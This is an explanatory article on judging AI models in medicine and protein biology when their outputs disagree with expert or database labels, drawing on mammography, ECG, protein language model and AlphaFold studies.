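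Even an angiogram can miss a blockage if the clot dissolves first. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (March 2026) covers 2,523 US patients whom doctors had sent for emergency angiography. Among those with a heart attack and an identifiable culprit artery, the ECG model flagged 96.3% of patients with little or no blood flow in that artery and 86.9% of those with normal flow. A flag in a patient with normal flow could be a false alarm about a blockage, or it could be right about one that cleared before the angiogram.

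AI models can also help doctors avoid unnecessary emergency procedures. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (December 2025) examined 304 emergency call-outs of a hospital's catheter team, 118 of which were false alarms. The model correctly identified 86 of these as false alarms. It also found 89.2% of the 186 true cases, against 68.3% for the traditional criterion. Doctors who followed the model alone would have spared 86 patients an unnecessary procedure but risked delaying treatment for the about 20 patients whose true cases it missed.

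The Swedish and US studies and the study of call-outs ran the models on stored ECGs. They are good evidence that the traditional criterion misses many blocked arteries. To find out whether patients do better when doctors act on a model's answer, researchers need to compare patients treated with and without it.

### Mammograms first counted as false alarms

If an AI flags a mammogram and the radiologists see nothing wrong, standard scoring counts the flag as a false positive. *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk with Initial Concordance* (Hall, 2025) reports on a Korean study that followed 82,899 women for a median of 5.3 years. Within five years, breast cancer developed in 5.9 per 1,000 women whom neither the radiologist nor the AI had flagged, and in 37.4 per 1,000 women flagged by both. Compared with the unflagged group, women flagged only by the AI had 2.3 times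 the risk, and those flagged only by a radiologist had 1.15 times the risk.

The last two figures are not a fair comparison, because the study counted only cancers found later and radiologists' flags normally lead to further tests right away. The women flagged only by the AI had no such tests, so any cancers they already had could still be found later. The result still shows that the AI's flags contained information the radiologists had missed.

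However, most of these women did not develop cancer within five years. Even among those with dense breasts, who made up 87% of the cohort, a little over 19 per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI did.

*AI as an independent second reader in detection of clinically relevant breast* (2025) reports similar results from the Netherlands. It simulated replacing the second radiologist with an AI on 42,236 mammograms and followed the women for four years. One radiologist and the AI together flagged 29 cancers that appeared between screenings and 38 that doctors found even later. They detected about 49 more cancers overall than two radiologists did, but recalls rose from 1,244 to 2,112.

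In Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, one of the researchers, Suzanne van Winkel, says that a tumour often appears later where the AI gave a supposed false positive, so the AI "was right earlier". "Often" overstates the frequency, since nobody found cancer within four years in 1,763 of the 2,112 recalls.

### Was the cancer already there?

A later cancer doesn't prove that the AI's earlier flag was right. The cancer may have developed after the scan, and the AI may have picked up signs of high risk or flagged the breast by chance. Cancer is also more common after radiologists' false alarms. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a Swedish study in which 11.3% of women with a false-positive mammogram developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of similar women without one. *Choice of Assessment and Subsequent Risk of Breast Cancer among Women*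 cites research showing that missed cancers can't fully explain this kind of difference.

Researchers can estimate how many early flags are due to chance by counting flags among women who stay healthy. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of three AI systems, each set to flag 10% of women without cancer. Ten years before diagnosis, the systems flagged 12.7 to 17% of the women who would develop cancer, so chance alone would produce most of those flags. Four years before diagnosis, they flagged about 25%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

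A woman's other breast provides an even closer comparison, since it shares her age, genes and general health. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* used data from 116,495 Norwegian women who had at least three consecutive screenings. In women whose cancer was found at screening, the average AI score of the affected breast rose from 19.2 to 30.8 and then 82.7 over three rounds, while that of the other breast fell from 9.5 to 5.0. If the scores had reflected only a woman's general risk, they should have been similar for both breasts.

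The position of the AI's mark is more direct evidence. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 cancers in women whom at least one of two AI models had scored high both two and four years earlier.

| Time of mammogram | Model A marked the cancer's location | Model B marked the cancer's location |
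|---|---|---|
| Four years before diagnosis | 61% | 57% |
| Two years before | 81% | 75% |
| At diagnosis | 98% | 94% |

About four in ten of the earliest flags therefore pointed to the wrong place, though a simple count of later cancers would have marked them as correct. Early flags can also be rare. Model A gave high scores to both earlier mammograms for only 43 of 281 women whose cancer was later found at screening.

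In the same study, two radiologists looked at the old mammograms again, knowing where each cancer had later appeared. Of the 26 mammograms on which model A had marked the right place four years early, they judged 23 to be normal or too nonspecific to justify a recall. A panel asked at the time, without knowing where the cancers would appear, would almost certainly have ruled against the AI.

In other cases, follow-up supports the radiologists. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, also from 2026, Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 mammograms that both models had ranked in the riskiest 5%, from women who then went six years without cancer. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless. When the reviewers could compare the images with the women's older mammograms, they judged 93% normal, against 58% without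 them. The reviewers knew the women had stayed cancer-free, which probably made them more confident. Since the researchers selected the women for staying cancer-free, these figures can't show how often the AI is wrong.

A randomised trial can test whether acting on the AI's advice changes women's outcomes. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* reports the 2026 results of a trial with 105,934 women. With AI support, 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer appear between screenings, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a substantial increase in missed cancers unlikely. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both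 groups.

### How outcomes can mislead

Treatment can make a correct grade look wrong. Suppose surgeons operate on every knee graded "severe" and on none graded "moderate". If the operations work well, the "severe" patients may end up in less pain than the "moderate" patients, even though their knees were worse when graded. Testing a model on old records keeps its answers from affecting treatment, but the expert's grade has usually already affected the treatment those patients received. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing patients who had the same treatment or by using an outcome measured before treatment, as was mostly the case in the knee study and with the angiograms.

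The expert's decision can also determine which outcomes anyone records. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish mammograms. At a threshold set to match the radiologists' overall sensitivity, the results were:

| Cancers | AI | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|
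| Found at screening | 1,166 | 1,252 |
| Appeared after a negative screening | 126 | 39 |
| Total | 1,292 | 1,291 |

The first row includes only cancers in women whom the screening radiologists recalled, which favours the radiologists. The second row includes cancers that screening missed, which favours the AI. An evaluator who used only one row would find a clear winner, although the radiologists and the AI have practically equal totals.

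Finding more cancers is also not always better. Some would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, so finding them leads to treatment she did not need. An AI that detects many such cancers would look accurate in the records but still do harm.

Long follow-up also delays the answer. The Dutch mammograms date from 2016 to 2018, and the results came out in 2025. By then, developers may have replaced the software, and the study can't show whether a new version makes the same mistakes.

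Finally, an outcome may measure something the grade was never meant to predict. The Kellgren–Lawrence scale describes visible joint damage, which a radiologist can grade correctly in a patient who feels no pain. The network could therefore predict pain better than the grades do even if the radiologists read every X-ray correctly. Its better predictions do show that the grade is a poor measure of pain, which matters when doctors use it to help decide who gets a knee replacement.

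## When a model's internal features disagree with a protein database

When a model disagrees with a label in a protein database, researchers can't check the label against a later outcome, as they sometimes can with a medical diagnosis, so they need other evidence.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape and does a job in the cell. UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, holds over 253 million sequences, but experts have thoroughly reviewed fewer than 0.3% of them, according to *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning*. Curators of the reviewed part, Swiss-Prot, record details such as which residues bind a metal. A missing label may mean that the protein lacks the property or that nobody has recorded it yet.

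### Features inside a protein language model

A protein language model learns from sequences much as a text model learns from sentences. The training program hides about 15% of the residues, and the model predicts them from the rest. ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, gets no information about function or shape. Its smallest version has six layers, each of which represents every residue with 320 numbers.

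These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because the same number can be high for several unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one residue:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *x* is the model's list of 320 numbers for a residue and *b* is a constant list. Each *d* is a feature's own fixed list, and each *f* is that feature's activation, or how strongly it is present. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

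(error in rebuilding *x*)² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The second term penalises activity, so the network sets most activations to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt numbers less accurate.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer of ESM-2 and compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, while at most 46 of the layer's original 320 numbers did. When they shuffled ESM-2's internal weights, which destroys what it has learned, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds still matched single amino acids. The biological matches therefore depend on ESM-2's training.

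### Matching a feature to a label

To compare a feature with a concept, Simon and Zou choose an activation threshold and count the feature as "on" wherever it exceeds that threshold. They then calculate:

precision = "on" residues that carry the label / all "on" residues

recall = labelled regions with at least one "on" residue / all labelled regions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

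Recall is counted by region because features are often narrower than labels. Feature 7653 is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of residues long. It was never wrong on the 45 such domains in the test data, yet its recall was only 0.011 when counted by residue, compared with 1 when counted by region. A feature matches a concept if its F1 exceeds 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

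The calculation treats every missing label as proof that the concept is absent. Suppose a feature detects a motif (a short, recurring pattern of residues) perfectly and is active on one residue in each of the 60 proteins that have it. If curators have labelled the motif in 48 of them, the other 12 count as false positives. Precision is 80% and F1 is 0.89. If curators have labelled only 15, precision falls to 25% and F1 to 0.40, so this perfect detector counts as unmatched. With full recall, F1 exceeds 0.5 only if curators have labelled more than a third of the true cases.

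### Three features with missing labels

Simon and Zou looked at proteins on which a well-matched feature was strongly active but Swiss-Prot had no label. Feature 939 is active on a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a large family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix label. In the unlabelled protein, the residues around the active position closely resembled the labelled motifs. InterPro, a database that combines several other protein resources, lists a Nudix motif for that protein.

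Feature 436 is active along a stretch of about 80 residues in Peptidase S1 domains, which are found in enzymes that cut other proteins. It is also active on such domains in proteins that lack the Swiss-Prot label, where other databases had already identified the domains. For the protein that Simon and Zou illustrate, as for the Nudix protein, InterPro confirms the domain's presence but not its exact position.

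Feature 9046 is active in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. One of these enzymes has labelled binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium, right beside the residues where the feature is active. Simon and Zou suggest that the enzymes without these labels have binding sites in the corresponding places. Nobody has validated these predictions.

Simon and Zou conclude that apparent false positives often reveal missing annotations, but a few chosen examples can't establish how often this happens. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) searched more systematically by comparing the shapes of the regions where a feature was active. They report at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape. Most of these are also additions to existing categories, which are easier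 to support than a new category.

### How many features match something known

The share of features that match a database depends heavily on what counts as a match. In *InterPLM*, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of features across layers. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) applied a similar test to a general-purpose language model they had taught to predict protein shapes and functions. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) applied a looser test to ESM-2, the model studied in *InterPLM*.

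| Features from | What counts as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| RumiFold, after training on protein functions | Predicts a Swiss-Prot concept better than an untrained set of features does | 13.7% |
| ESM-C, the protein model that supplies RumiFold's input | The same | 21.3% |
| Untrained set of features | The same | 1.1% |
| ESM-2, three layers | Fits a labelled region in InterPro better than chance | 42–68% |
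| ESM-2, three layers | Fits any database label, sequence pattern, position or local shape better than chance | 87–95% |

Lu and colleagues point out that their scores are lower bounds, because missing Swiss-Prot labels count against a feature. The high shares from Setlur and colleagues may instead be too high. To test local shape, Setlur and colleagues trained a program to predict where a feature is active from the bends, twists and contacts of the chain around each residue, then checked whether its predictions beat randomly shuffled ones.

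A feature is typically active on only about 1% of a protein's residues, so random guessing scores around 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A feature with a score of 0.1 can therefore be predicted clearly better than chance but still poorly. Of the features that passed the shape test, 82 to 95%, depending on the layer, scored below 0.3. The shapes mostly came from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that using one model's predictions to explain another is potentially circular.

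### Why an unmatched feature is not yet a discovery

Some unmatched features correspond to things biologists already know. Feature 8386 in *InterPLM* detects the hexapeptide beta helix, which Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Others may correspond to parts of a known concept. Setlur and colleagues describe four features with the same InterPro label, each active on a different part of the labelled domain. This doesn't show that the parts have separate functions.

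An unmatched feature can also reflect a statistical pattern with no biological importance. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined models of gene activity in single cells, where 41 to 55% of features had no label from an ontology. Between 95 and 98.5% of these were active together with labelled features. This is weak evidence that their meanings are related, because 6 to 12 groups of co-active features covered nearly all the features, so almost any feature would share a group with a labelled one. The paper concludes that most unlabelled features are probably not random noise, but that this alone doesn't make them biologically meaningful.

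A convincing description of a feature can't distinguish a discovery from an artefact either, if every feature gets a description. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a set of 16,384 features, and GPT-5 had written a description of every one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions of the model's features, and Simon and Zou tested them by having Claude use each description to predict how active the feature would be on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. This shows that many features respond to something consistent, though Claude also received information about the proteins from Swiss-Prot.

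Changing a feature's activation shows whether the model uses it. Simon and Zou took features that respond to a repeating pattern with the amino acid glycine at every third position, and raised their activation at a single glycine. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. The experiment is good evidence about how ESM-2 makes its predictions, but it can't establish what a protein does in a cell.

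*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats useful features with no known function as a source of hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. That seems right, since a feature alone does not establish a mechanism, just as a cluster of brain tumours alone did not justify a new diagnosis.

### A check of 453 predicted enzyme functions

About a quarter of the proteins in the well-studied bacterium *E. coli* have no precisely known function. DeepECTransformer, a model trained on proteins with known functions, predicted what more than 450 of these proteins do, and its developers tested three of the predictions in the laboratory. Each prediction was an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code that classifies a reaction from its general type down to the specific reaction.

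de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, examined 453 of these predictions one by one. They searched the literature and several databases for each protein. They rejected a prediction if experiments pointed to a different function, if *E. coli* lacks the predicted function, or if another protein was already known to perform it without a backup.

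| Finding | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Right, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Right, but less precise than existing knowledge | 27 |
| Right, with published support that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted: function belongs to a related protein | 42 |
| Contradicted: other reasons | 77 |
| Same EC number wrongly repeated across proteins | 126 |

The last three rows add up to 245 predictions, or 54%, that de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues judged inconsistent with the evidence. Many of the correct predictions were also unimpressive because they repeated known functions. Of the 136 predicted functions that UniProt already listed, 121 had the same EC number there, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version of UniProt used to train the model.

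Some of the model's predictions contradicted basic facts. It predicted that the protein YjhQ makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* does not produce mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed to make it. It also assigned YrhB a reaction that another protein, QueD, already carries out. Mutants without QueD lose that activity, so YrhB evidently can't replace QueD.

Errors involving related proteins are harder to spot. Gene duplication produces copies, called paralogs, that can evolve different functions while their proteins remain similar. YegV belongs to a family of enzymes that attach phosphate to sugars. The model got the first three parts of YegV's EC number right, but the last part, which specifies the sugar, belonged to a related enzyme, KdgK.

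The repeated predictions suggest that the model defaults to common labels when a sequence gives it little useful information. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, which bacteria use to sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembled a known histidine kinase family, and experiments had already established other functions for eight of them. As a whole, the repeated predictions are weaker evidence of error than the 119 contradicted predictions, because de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues judged many of the repeated ones by protein family rather than by experiments on each protein.

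They also estimated which residues had influenced the model. A few residues stood out in correct predictions, often ones known to matter for the reaction, while none stood out much in wrong predictions. This difference might help researchers choose which predictions to test, but the comparison used group averages, so it doesn't show how well the difference would separate individual correct predictions from wrong ones.

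The critique covers one model, so its 54% is not an error rate for newer ones. Unfamiliar proteins are still difficult, though. On a test of predicted functions where 1 is a perfect score, RumiFold scored 0.683 overall and 0.508 on proteins less than 50% identical to any in its training data. Hu and colleagues withheld whole groups of enzymes from training, then had their method predict only which of seven broad classes each enzyme belonged to. It was right 47.7% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing.

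Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. They found these groups by searching the names of the proteins' domains for enzyme-related words, not by using the model's features, and no experiments have tested the candidates yet.

### When AlphaFold exposed an error in an experimental structure

Disagreements about a protein's shape are easier to settle because the experiment leaves a record that researchers can recheck. X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy produce a three-dimensional density map, and researchers fit a model of the protein's atoms into it. They deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, which is the usual reference for predicted structures.

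When a map is blurry, researchers may trace the path of the chain correctly but assign residues to positions shifted along it, which is called a register error. Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, looked for such errors by comparing which residues touch each other in the deposited model and in AlphaFold 2's prediction. Their program flagged a stretch if shifting at least five consecutive residues along the chain improved the match. It dropped cases in which AlphaFold 2 had low confidence or predicted a very different shape.

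They applied this to 16,662 structures with a resolution of 3 to 5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a larger number means a blurrier map). About one in six structures contained a suspected register error, but these affected only 2.3% of residues. Two-thirds of the suspected errors were shifts of a single residue.

*Using deep-learning predictions of inter-residue distances for model validation* describes a 4.2-ångström structure of a protein that blocks a bacterial defence system. The whole chain of 326 residues appeared to be out of register by ten residues. Another team's structure of the same protein, deposited three years later at 2.57 ångströms, had the register that the prediction supported and clearly fit its density map better.

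For 403 suspected errors, Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues found a sharper structure of the same protein. In 350 of these cases (87%), their method detected no register error in the sharper structure, which suggests that better data had corrected the mistake. This check is not fully independent, because AlphaFold 2 had trained on many of these structures. A more direct check is the fit to the density map, which improved in about 80% of cases after the program replaced the suspect stretches.

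Another check gave less support. The program checkMySequence, which looks for register errors using the maps alone, could have found 1,556 of the suspected errors but flagged only 90. It works less well on blurry maps, so the structures it didn't flag may still contain errors. A register error also doesn't necessarily invalidate a study. *Sequence-assignment validation in protein crystal structure models with checkMySequence* describes several that did not affect the original researchers' conclusions.

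Some flags were false alarms. The human protein calcineurin can take two valid shapes, and when the program changed one into the other, the result fit the map worse. Two high-resolution structures of the bacterial protein FimH had different registers, and the maps clearly supported both. For a small tick protein, the crystal structures agreed with two structures from a different experimental method, so AlphaFold 2 either was wrong or had predicted another possible shape.

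### When the experiment contradicted AlphaFold

Researchers had suggested that AlphaFold's predictions might sometimes be more accurate than the deposited models, because parts of those models rest on unclear data. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this on 102 high-quality density maps in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*. They computed the maps without the deposited models, because a model's mistakes can carry over into a map computed from it. They used AlphaFold's predictions to help produce the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

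The deposited models still fit the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or had whole sections at the wrong angle, but correcting for this raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

Terwilliger and colleagues also compared pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein was packed differently, to find out how much a protein's shape varies between experiments.

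| Measure | AlphaFold against experiment | Two experiments on the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Typical position error (median) | 0.6 ångströms | 0.3 ångströms |
| Positions off by more than 2 ångströms | About 10% | 5% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the map | 7% | 2% |

For AlphaFold, the first two rows include only residues predicted with very high confidence, while the last row also includes those predicted with moderate confidence. The last row concerns side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. Residues that researchers had singled out as important in their papers were no more reliable. Of 733 such residues, 53 (7%) had side chains incompatible with the map. An error of this size may not matter for comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead someone trying to fit a drug into a binding site.

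These results are compatible with AlphaFold 2's success at finding register errors. Terwilliger and colleagues compared exact atomic positions using good maps, while Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues looked for coarse mistakes in blurry ones. Whether the model or the reference is more likely to be wrong depends on how accurate each is, as with wrong labels in a benchmark. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't account for bound molecules or chemical conditions, so it can miss a shape that a protein takes only when they are present.

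### Evidence from genomes and living cells

Protein function has no equivalent of the density map, and even a positive laboratory test may not settle what a protein does. DeepECTransformer's developers had confirmed three of its predictions in a test tube, and the three fared very differently when de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues considered other evidence.

An independent classification of YgfF's enzyme family supported the prediction, putting the protein in the subgroup with the predicted function. The prediction for YjdM remained uncertain. YjdM broke down a compound called phosphonoacetate in the test tube, and its gene in *E. coli* sits beside genes for breaking down related compounds. Bacteria often keep genes for the same task together, so this position suggests the predicted role, but in most other species the gene is somewhere else. Earlier genetic experiments had also contradicted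 the role.

YciO was the clearest false discovery. The model predicted that it does the same job as its relative TsaC, which helps modify the RNA molecules that carry amino acids. YciO carried out the reaction in the test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC under similar conditions, and it does not do TsaC's job in living cells. In many species, its gene lies near one for an enzyme that processes a different kind of RNA. Unlike TsaC, YciO also has a positively charged patch that probably binds RNA. Its weak activity may be left over from a common ancestor.

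Independent databases are most useful for checking simpler claims, such as whether a protein contains a known motif. They can confirm the Nudix label because other curators or programs have already recorded the motif. They are less reliable for telling related enzymes apart, because many automatic systems copy a function from one relative to another, and two databases that copied the same mistake would agree. According to de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, this copying can give up to 80% of a family's members the wrong function.

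A prediction about the mouse protein DORIP1 still lacks this kind of evidence. The protein binds a dopamine receptor, and nobody has established that it is an enzyme. RumiFold predicted in its written answer that DORIP1 may cut other proteins. The answer depended most on two residues that are far apart in the sequence but only 3.8 ångströms apart in the predicted structure. That arrangement is plausible for such an enzyme, but RumiFold's separate function classifier gave the same activity a low score. Lu and colleagues present the idea as an untested hypothesis. A test-tube experiment could show whether DORIP1 can cut proteins, but experiments in cells would be needed to show whether that is its function.
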